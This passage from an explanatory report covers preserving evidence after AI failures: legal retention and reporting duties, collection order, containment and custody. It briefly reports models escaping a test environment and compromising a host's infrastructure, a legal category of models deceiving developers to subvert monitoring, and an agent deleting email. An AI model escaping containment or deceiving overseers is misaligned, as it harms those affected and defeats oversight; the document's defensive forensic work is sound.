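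In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since 2019. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot that autumn and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a hacker known as greentheonly searched a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and Tesla's automatic confirmation that it had received the snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is openly hostile to the company, adds that the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, recovered the file's name, checksum and server path. Tesla admitted that it had held the data all along.

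The car's own copy was deleted routinely. According to testimony that Thadani and Siddiqui cite, Teslas normally mark the local copy for deletion once the company confirms it has received the data. An analyst who knew only that the data had disappeared from the car minutes after a fatal crash might easily have suspected a cover-up.

The two sides disagreed about why Tesla couldn't find the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had indexed the snapshot correctly and that someone had later tried to delete it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of persuading a police investigator not to request the snapshot and later trying to delete or overwrite the data on the car's computer.

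Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Tesla (2025) argues in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' experts confirmed that the relevant data was not deleted or corrupted.

Smith also told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. This argument is weak because both sides claimed that the data helped them. The plaintiffs made a video from the data in which the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla said the video showed that an attentive driver could have reacted, and the plaintiffs said it showed that the car had failed to warn the driver.

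In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. She found the company negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. In August a jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla argued that the evidence about its data handling had unfairly inflamed the jury, but in February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states have since asked a federal appeals court to throw it out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also opposes the verdict, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

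Even if Tesla's account of its search is accurate, its conclusion was stronger than the evidence. By its own description, it normally receives a snapshot after a crash. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cars send one after 95 per cent of such crashes and that a search finds 90 per cent of those sent. After a failed search, the probability that the car had sent the snapshot would be

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05} \approx 66\%$$

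On those figures, the snapshot was still more likely than not to have reached Tesla. Tesla searched for two identifiers that both depended on its own indexing, so a single indexing fault could have made both searches fail. The car's computer could have provided an independent check, but Tesla understood that the police had it.

The police had themselves put that computer at risk in June 2019, when Corporal David Riso took the car's two control units to a Tesla service centre for help retrieving the data. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the inspection. Moore testified that switching the unit on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and that these could have damaged the snapshot. When Tesla proposed in 2024 to switch the unit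 on again to see what it held, greentheonly objected strongly, and after long negotiations he worked from the forensic copy instead.

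## Duties to keep evidence and duties to delete it

Laws and contracts also affect how long a trace lasts. Some require a company to keep its logs for months, while others require it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Both kinds of rule can apply to the same conversation.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. It distinguishes the provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells a credit-scoring system is its provider, even if another company hosts the model inside it. An assistant that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't protect the evidence of the wrong payment.

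*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages or tool calls. It sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, presents much the same list as a minimum for every high-risk system, but the article doesn't support that reading.

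A system could therefore comply and still leave an investigator without the context the model received. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that typical logs also miss failures in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. For example, a log might show that a loan officer approved a refusal but not whether the officer had read the reasons.

Article 19, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, which excludes the request log of an outside company that hosts the model. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum.

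None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them about a week before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

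A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. So a lender could run an unchanged system for years without these duties. If it replaced the model, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change.

### Reporting an incident before changing the system

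According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first.

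The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before it carries out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, though it doesn't need their permission.

Article 73 refers to investigations, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) extends the duty to inform to any change that could harm the assessment, such as software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring and modified log files. Turning on detailed logging in OpenClaw would be a configuration change and could also delete the old runtime logs, so a responder could break the rule while trying to collect evidence.

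Neither Article 73 nor the draft's paragraphs on alteration make an exception for an urgent fix. Those paragraphs end their list of examples with a blank, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. The practical answer is probably to send a short, incomplete report and copy whatever the fix would destroy before making the fix. The draft's examples also leave unclear whether a provider breaks the rule by letting an automatic clean-up job run as usual.

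Article 73 presumably has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk start, and the Omnibus postponed those rules. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the general date of 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka gives the later dates for incident reporting too.

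A separate reporting duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office a power much like a hold. The Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary, and can fine a company that disobeys. These powers cover systems built by the same company as the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems in very large online platforms.

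### What US reporting deadlines imply

Three US states have passed laws on incidents involving frontier models, the most capable models from the largest developers. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

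Suppose a company deletes logs after 30 days and discovers a reportable incident 25 days after it happened. The table shows what would be left at the reporting deadline.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Log with a 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | Day 26 | Present |
| EU, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Day 27 | Present |
| New York | 72 hours | Day 28 | Present |
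| EU, death | 10 days | Day 35 | Gone |
| EU, other serious incidents | 15 days | Day 40 | Gone |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | Day 40 | Gone |

If a company waited until the deadline to gather its evidence, it could meet the longer reporting limits and still have nothing to attach to the report. It may also need the evidence earlier, to decide whether the incident is reportable. One of California's categories of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company could hardly judge whether an incident fits that category without the transcript.

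A duty to report an incident does not by itself require a developer to keep the evidence. California requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years, but this doesn't cover incident logs. In New York, too, a developer could meet the reporting deadline and lose the logs a week later. Illinois has a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors who review a full year will need older records than a 72-hour report does, but an audit requirement doesn't by itself specify which logs a developer must keep.

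### Lost evidence in US courts

In US litigation, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The duty covers information relevant to the dispute and overrides the company's usual deletion schedule. In the payment example, a letter from the unpaid supplier threatening to sue would almost certainly trigger the duty. An internal message calling the payment a legal risk might also trigger it.

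Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court can do if electronic information is then lost. It applies only if the party should have preserved the information, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and other evidence cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

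Suppose the company restarts its assistant after receiving the supplier's letter, and the restart deletes the runtime log. If the transcript and the bank's records contain the same facts, they replace the log and the rule provides no remedy. If the log was the only record of the tools offered to the model, the supplier could ask for a remedy, such as permission to tell the jury about the loss. Carelessness alone wouldn't justify the harshest penalties. If the assistant itself had deleted the log, the court would presumably ask what the company had done to prevent it.

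The rule would also be hard to apply to Tesla's missing snapshot, because the plaintiffs eventually recovered it from the car's computer. It covers only information that once existed, so it doesn't penalise a company for never having recorded the context window.

### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims, but a vague hope that old logs might be useful is a weak ground for refusal.

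The amended AI Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. But a provider of a high-risk system must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If applicants rejected by the system later complained that the correction had failed, investigators might be unable to repeat the original test. The provider would still have a record of why it needed the data, and it could also save the test's code and summary results, which needn't identify anyone.

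Contracts can shorten the period further. Under a zero-retention agreement, a later hold on the host's copy may have nothing to preserve.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case put these duties in conflict. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, and the publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete their conversations, which would leave a biased sample.

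On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The order affected the free version and most paid versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who used OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu.

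OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and it called the publishers' suspicion about deletions speculative. It put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Some users tried to intervene in the case to protect their conversations, but the court refused to let them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

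The two sides later agreed to end the general duty, and Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations from 26 September onwards, except those from accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

The dispute then moved from keeping conversations to handing them over. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size but later wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, citing protections for users that included the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules.

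If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a publisher's article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, with a standard error of about 14. That sample is enough to estimate how often it happened, but it would probably miss any particular conversation. The case for saving every conversation is therefore stronger when the dispute is about a single event, but then a legal hold can usually be narrow.

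### Records that engineers couldn't read

Evidence can exist and still be inaccessible. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another could insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third, a compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token.

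The faults affected different models and hardware at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's usual tests didn't clearly show the decline. Its privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that these limits protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

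In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how much sooner engineers would have found the faults with full access to conversations. Overlapping faults and weak tests would have slowed them down anyway. Under a 30-day retention limit, a conversation from 5 August would have been deleted on 4 September, the day Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault. Anthropic asked users to keep submitting examples of bad answers and said it would develop better debugging tools without sacrificing privacy. A user who submits a conversation gives engineers both a copy and permission to read it, but people can only report faults they notice.

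### How long to keep the logs

The best argument for long retention is that failures often come to light late. Anthropic took at least six months to find one of its cases of unauthorised access. The AI Office also has five years to penalise an infringement, but the Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. A company that deletes its logs at that point may have no evidence to defend itself if the AI Office acts in the fourth year. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public incident databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive records such as a model's reasoning, so outsiders are unlikely to have a substitute for the deleted logs.

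However, a stored conversation can leak, be read by a curious employee or end up as evidence in a lawsuit between other people. Users tell assistants about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and they may say less if they expect a permanent record. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues note that research on de-anonymisation has shown that this protection is limited.

A simple model shows how the balance shifts. If a service keeps conversations for $L$ days, the number exposed in a breach is proportional to $L$. If the delay before anyone notices a failure averages $m$ days and follows an exponential distribution, the chance that the log still exists at that point is

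$$P = 1 - e^{-L/m}$$

If the delay averages 40 days, an invented figure, a 30-day limit preserves the log in 53 per cent of cases, a 90-day limit in 89 per cent and a 180-day limit in 99 per cent. Raising the limit from 30 to 180 days exposes six times as many conversations but nearly doubles the chance of having the evidence. Raising it from 180 to 360 days doubles the exposure and adds about one percentage point. Real delays may well have a longer tail, which would make the last increase more useful.

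Companies can combine a short default retention period with a hold on the relevant conversations when someone reports a problem. In the payment example, the hold could cover one assistant's sessions since 1 March rather than every customer's conversations. This is much less intrusive than the order against OpenAI, but it still depends on someone noticing the failure before the conversations are deleted.

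Redaction works only if investigators can still check the detail in dispute. Deleting every account number would protect customers but also destroy the evidence that the assistant paid the wrong account. The software could instead replace each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number would always produce the same code, so an investigator with the key could check whether the assistant had used the supplier's correct account. The company would have to store the key separately from the records, because anyone who had both could try possible numbers until one matched.

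Sealed storage keeps the full text but encrypts it, and people who don't run the service hold the key. After a reported failure, they could open one session and record who read it. They could destroy the key when the retention period ends. Sealing reduces casual access and makes a leak less harmful, but a court could still order the company to unseal the data. Someone who wants a conversation never to appear in a lawsuit therefore still needs it deleted.

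Some of the most useful records contain little personal data and can be kept for years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend freezing configuration versions, and Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of safeguards, approvals and changes in permissions. A company could delete conversations after 90 days and still establish, two years later, who loosened the assistant's permissions on 1 March and which model version it was set to use.

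## In what order to collect the evidence

Even a company that keeps good records will lose some evidence after a failure, because some traces will expire or change while its staff copy others. The standard advice is to start with whatever will disappear soonest.

### The classical order of volatility

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, gave that advice to system administrators. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published their guide as RFC 3227. Their example of an order of volatility runs from the most to the least volatile:

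1. processor registers and cache
2. working memory, with the lists of running processes and network routes
3. temporary files
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. the physical configuration and network layout
7. archival media

They also advise collecting all the evidence before analysing it, and leaving the machine on until collection is complete. A shutdown clears the memory, and an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. Investigators should bring their own tools on read-only media, because an intruder may have tampered with the programs on the machine, and should avoid commands that change the access time of every file. Several people can collect evidence from different machines in parallel, but collection on any one machine should go step by step.

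Brezinski and Killalea offer the list only as an example and tell investigators to establish the right order for each system. The list puts logs on other machines after the disk, for instance, but investigators would have to collect those logs earlier if the log service deleted entries after 24 hours.

### Nine layers for AI systems

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun proposed an order for collecting evidence from AI systems. It follows the stages of running and training a model rather than types of storage.

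| Layer, most volatile first | Reason for its place |
|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory, including the KV cache | New data may overwrite it within or between requests |
| 2. Assembled context window | It usually disappears with the request unless software saved it |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a capture that was already running can record them |
| 4. Working memory of the server and agent software | Memory forensics can recover it in principle, but few tools can interpret AI software |
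| 5. Serving logs | They are usually recoverable if someone had turned logging on |
| 6. Retrieval store | It is recoverable, but changes as people add, remove or re-index documents |
| 7. Agent memory and records of tool calls | They are recoverable if the agent software records them |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | They are fairly stable, and easy to copy for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and its history | This is the most stable layer |

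Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the workflow built on this order a first scaffold, "not a validated standard", and nobody has evaluated it across a set of real investigations. The layers also overlap in how long they last. OpenClaw's register of subagents belongs to layer 7 but may last only an hour, while a serving log in layer 5 can last for months. Training software may delete a checkpoint within hours. For the customer of a hosted model, layer 8 can change overnight if the provider replaces the model. The list is most useful as a checklist of layers. To decide what to copy first, an investigator needs to know the system's actual retention limits.

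### Access to the evidence

Only an investigator with white-box access can collect all nine layers, even in principle. A company that uses another company's model usually has grey-box access, and an outside regulator starts with black-box access. Real access is often patchier than these levels, so an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

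Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the longest-lived evidence is often the hardest for the injured party to reach. The weights and training data may best explain why a model misbehaved, but they usually stay with the provider. The most volatile evidence often exists only if someone set up recording beforehand. A client who lost money on an assistant's advice may have only a chat history and a bank statement.

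Dehghantanha and Homayoun's practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however informative the durable evidence might be. That order makes sense for copying evidence, but investigators shouldn't delay requests to other companies until the copying is done. A request takes minutes to write and perhaps weeks to answer, and the provider may replace the model in the meantime. They also advise black-box investigators to ask for disclosure early.

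### Testing "most volatile first"

The rule leaves out how much each trace is worth and how long it takes to copy. Suppose trace $i$ has value $v_i$, disappears at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per hour and takes $c_i$ hours to capture. If its capture finishes $T_i$ hours after collection starts, the expected value saved is

$$v_i e^{-\lambda_i T_i}$$

When losses are small, this is close to $v_i(1 - \lambda_i T_i)$, so the expected loss is about $v_i \lambda_i T_i$. The best order minimizes the sum of these losses.

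To find it, take two traces, A and B, that come one after the other, with work on the pair starting at time $t$. If A goes first, the expected loss from the pair is

$$v_A\lambda_A(t + c_A) + v_B\lambda_B(t + c_A + c_B)$$

If B goes first, it is

$$v_B\lambda_B(t + c_B) + v_A\lambda_A(t + c_A + c_B)$$

The pair takes the same total time either way, so the swap doesn't affect any other trace. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that putting A first loses less when

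$$\frac{v_A\lambda_A}{c_A} > \frac{v_B\lambda_B}{c_B}$$

Any order that isn't descending by $v\lambda/c$ has at least one neighbouring pair out of order, and swapping that pair reduces the loss. Repeated swaps lead to the descending order, which is therefore the best. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule. The product $v\lambda$ is the value lost per hour of waiting, and dividing by $c$ moves quick jobs earlier because they delay the others only briefly.

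Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator has to capture a memory image ($v = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ per hour, $c = 1$ hour) and a transcript ($v = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$ per hour, $c = 0.1$ hour). The traditional rule puts the memory image first because it is twice as volatile. Ranking by $v\lambda/c$ puts the transcript first, because the ratio is 50 for the transcript and 2 for the memory image.

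| Order | Expected value of memory image | Expected value of transcript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory image first | $2e^{-1} = 0.74$ | $10e^{-0.55} = 5.77$ | 6.5 |
| Transcript first | $2e^{-1.1} = 0.67$ | $10e^{-0.05} = 9.51$ | 10.2 |

The investigator can choose correctly here with only rough values. If the other numbers stay the same, the investigator should collect the transcript first unless it is worth less than about a tenth as much as the memory image.

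"Most volatile first" gives the right order when traces are about equally valuable and take about the same time to copy. It also works for volatile evidence that is quick to save. A list of running processes with a value of 1, a loss rate of 1 and a capture time of 0.01 hours scores 100, so it should come before the transcript. An investigator therefore needn't treat working memory as a single item, and can save the process list in seconds, then the transcript, then the full memory image.

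The formula can rank evidence badly when losses are large. Suppose a cache is worth 10, takes an hour to capture and has a loss rate of 20 per hour. Its score is 200, but its chance of surviving the hour is about two in a billion. Trying to capture it first would reduce the transcript's expected value from 9.5 to 5.8 and almost certainly gain nothing. The investigator should skip the cache or find a way to freeze it.

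In *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value* (2016), Master, Chan and Bambos studied a more general version of this problem, in which value can decline in any pattern. Their main example was treating disaster patients, whose chances may worsen as they wait. They showed that finding the best order is computationally intractable in this general case. Of the three simple rules they compared, the most robust was to choose the job with the highest expected value on completion per hour of work.

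That rule would correctly skip the cache, but it ignores how long a trace can safely wait. It would put a permanent file worth 10 that takes six minutes to copy ahead of the equally quick transcript, because the transcript might disappear during copying. The delay would reduce the expected value by about 0.5. For a short list, an investigator can avoid both problems by using a computer to try every order, since five traces have only 120 possible orders.

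### Expiry dates and holds

A record with a fixed expiry date stays intact until that date and is then lost all at once, so $v\lambda/c$, which requires a steady loss rate, doesn't apply. If there is time to save every record, an investigator can do so by always collecting the one that expires soonest.

When there isn't time to collect everything, starting with the evidence that expires first can lose more valuable evidence. Suppose one log is worth 1 and expires in an hour, another is worth 10 and expires in an hour and a half, and each takes an hour to export. There is only time to save one, so starting with the log that expires first saves a value of 1 instead of 10. Master and colleagues found in simulations that taking the earliest deadline first sometimes did as well as their other rules, but that small changes in the situation made it perform poorly.

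A hold, which suspends deletion, should come before either calculation because it can remove many deadlines at once. Suppose ten logs will expire in six and a half hours and each takes an hour to export. One person can save only six. If that person first spends five minutes placing a hold, all ten are kept and the exports can wait until the next day.

A hold works only on deletion that someone can suspend. It can't suspend OpenClaw's built-in limit on runtime logs, for example, so an administrator has to copy those files before restarting the program. A hold also doesn't protect working memory or stop an agent from deleting records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends retention rules that prevent agents from expiring records in bulk, and at least one recovery copy that is offline or under separate administration.

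### Containment against preservation

Killing a harmful program is often the quickest way to stop it, but doing so clears its memory. In *CUSTOS*, Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) studied automated security systems that shut down suspicious programs without waiting for a person. On their test machine, killing a program that used 256 MiB of memory took about 9 milliseconds, but copying its memory took about 65.

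They then repeated the race with a container, a package that runs a program separately from others on the same machine. The kill destroyed the planted evidence in all 1,000 trials where it started at the same time as the copy, and in none of the 1,000 trials where it waited for the copy to finish. In a separate comparison, waiting added about 0.14 seconds. Snapshots taken every one or two seconds preserved long-lived evidence but missed a brief network connection to the attacker in all 200 trials at each interval.

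Moving the copy to permanent storage extended the total wait to about 1.3 seconds. Letting the program resume during this step cut its activity by only 12 per cent compared with no interference, whereas keeping it frozen throughout cut its activity by 98 per cent.

Large models take far longer to copy. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) captured a training job for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which occupied 54 GB of accelerator memory. The snapshot took 77 seconds on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and 146 seconds on an older A100, and the job was paused for most of that time. A server that answers requests may behave differently, but at five requests a second, a 77-second pause would delay 385 of them. At the time, the tool couldn't capture a job spread across several machines.

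Pausing a program before taking a snapshot can cause trouble because Nvidia's checkpointing tool can't lock a frozen program. Stoyanov and colleagues' software resumes the program, then stops it again by another method. Since a paused agent may start running again during this process, a responder should cut off a dangerous agent's network access and credentials before starting the snapshot.

| Action | What it stops | What it risks |
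|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and block the network | Payments, messages and other outside actions | Open connections drop, and hidden software may wipe the machine when it loses contact |
| Pause the process | Everything that process does | Other scripts keep running, and outside sessions may time out |
| Take a snapshot | Nothing, unless it also pauses the process | Harm may continue during the copying |
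| Kill the process | That process, at once | Its working memory is lost, and a restart may delete logs |
| Cut the power | Everything on the machine | All working memory is lost, and encrypted disks may become unreadable |

For most failures, a responder can revoke credentials, pause the process, take the snapshot and only then kill the process. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues of waiting work and taking snapshots of the agent's isolated workspaces. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also recommends making shared storage read-only, and notes that such steps limit the damage even when nobody knows where the fault is.

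*AIR* (2026) describes an automated system that works in a different order. It contains the incident, restores the environment to a safe state, and then extracts information to write a rule against similar incidents. That may be enough to prevent a repeat, but restoring the environment can overwrite the evidence of what went wrong, so someone should save a copy first if the incident will be investigated.

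Sometimes a responder should stop the system before collecting all the evidence. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. It tells teams to consult their lawyers before delaying containment. If people are in danger, or data is leaving and nobody can block the connection, the responder should kill the process. When Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email, terminating it destroyed little evidence, since the transcript was probably still on disk.

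Srinivasan and Paramadilok build this choice into their design. Each system gets a maximum wait, after which the kill goes ahead even if the copy is incomplete. The wait can be zero where the potential harm is high. Setting these limits in advance means an engineer doesn't have to choose during an incident.

Active wiping is the main exception to the advice against shutting down. Spichiger and Adelstein say that if a computer is being wiped, cutting the power is often better than trying to save its memory first. A program that wipes 10 GB a minute would destroy nearly 13 GB during a 77-second snapshot. If responders know which process is responsible, they can pause it, which stops the wiping and preserves the memory. But some evidence disappears too fast for any response. In Srinivasan and Paramadilok's tests, a program could exit in about 7 milliseconds or scrub its own memory in about 3,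 so only records already stored elsewhere were safe.

### Hashes and custody

Investigators need to be able to show that nobody has changed their copy of the evidence. They should hash each file as they collect it, lock away one copy and work on duplicates. If a store keeps changing, they should hash a snapshot of it, because a hash of the live store would be out of date as soon as someone added a document.

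Hashing the weights alone isn't enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists many other parts that could contain the fault, including adapters (small sets of extra weights), the tokenizer, conversation templates, start-up prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases and retrieval indexes.

A custody record covers what happened to the evidence after its discovery. Brezinski and Killalea want it to list who found and collected each item, where and when, who examined it, who held it during which period, how they stored it, and how it changed hands. NIST accepts that organisations may not follow formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never reach a court. But after an AI failure, it may take weeks to learn whether anyone will sue. Starting a record on the first day takes little effort, and nobody can write a reliable one later from memory.

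The record needs protection from tampering. In Srinivasan and Paramadilok's design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A separate service regularly signs a hash that covers the chain so far, so an intruder can't rebuild the chain undetected. The signed hashes exposed the alteration in all 1,000 tests, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

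A simpler precaution is a manifest, a list of the collected files and their hashes. If a company sends its manifest to an outside party on the first day, it can't later replace a file on the list without risking detection.

### A timed procedure for the financial adviser

Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented a case in which an assistant promotes a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. They describe what the financial firm, the model provider and an outside regulator could each preserve, but they don't set times for the steps. The schedule below is one way to time them, and it is as untested as their framework. Each party's schedule starts when it learns of the failure, so the regulator's first minutes may come days after the firm's.

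#### First minutes

| Party | Collects and hashes | Records custody | Asks others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Transcript of the session with the transaction | On-call engineer | Provider: a hold on logs and on the model version. Bank: a stop on the payment, and its records |
| Provider | Nothing yet, but places the hold | Security lead on duty | Firm: the time range and request identifiers |
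| Regulator | The complaint or report, with any outputs attached | Case officer | Both companies: a hold, confirmed in writing |

The engineer first revokes the transaction tool's credentials, because a second transaction could follow at any moment. The engineer then pauses the assistant, places a hold on the firm's own logs, conversations and retrieval store, and sends the requests. The next step is to copy the transcript, because this is quick and the transcript is very informative. The engineer writes down the time of each command and how far off the machine's clock is.

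#### First hour

| Party | Collects and hashes | Records custody | Asks others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Process list, runtime logs, agent memory, system prompt, tool settings and retrieval store, then a memory image | An employee who isn't repairing the system | Provider: the model version and settings used for the transaction |
| Provider | Request logs, serving configuration and records of which server handled each request | An employee outside the team that runs the model | Firm: permission to read the conversations |
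| Regulator | The companies' replies, including reported version names | Case officer | Both companies: a list of others that hold relevant records |

The firm orders its list by a rough estimate of $v\lambda/c$, so the memory image comes last. Someone other than the engineer takes over the custody record, because investigators may later have to examine the engineer's actions.

The provider may also want to act quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists measures that providers could include in their response plans, such as isolating the servers that run the model, freezing fine-tuning and rolling back to a known-safe checkpoint. Before a rollback, the provider should save the current configuration and make sure it has a copy of the deployed weights. If the AI Act's rule on altering a system applies, the provider must also inform the authorities first. The cache from the transaction has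 probably gone by now, so looking for it would be a poor use of the hour.

#### First day

| Party | Collects and hashes | Records custody | Asks others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | All conversations since the steering began, logs of the policy checks, and results of test runs | The same employee | Clients: their copies of the advice, and their account settings |
| Provider | Weights, adapters, tokenizer, templates and fine-tuning data, with signed hashes | The same employee | Data suppliers: their original files |
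| Regulator | Manifests from both companies, and its own test conversations | Case officer | Both companies: manifests now, files later |

The weights can be collected this late because they are stable as long as the hold is in place. At a gigabyte a second, hashing 200 GB of weights takes about three and a half minutes. The firm's test runs are more urgent because the provider may soon change the model. These runs repeat the recorded contexts with the transaction tool disconnected.

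The regulator asks for manifests before files because manifests reveal little confidential information and the companies can send them quickly. If a file arrives in the third week, the regulator can check it against the manifest from the first day.

The firm should also save the public documentation for the model and its tools as it stands that day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that incident reports link to archived versions of these pages from the time of the incident and include the exact model and system version, as well as settings such as temperature and random seeds.

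#### First month

| Party | Collects and hashes | Records custody | Asks others for |
|---|---|---|---|
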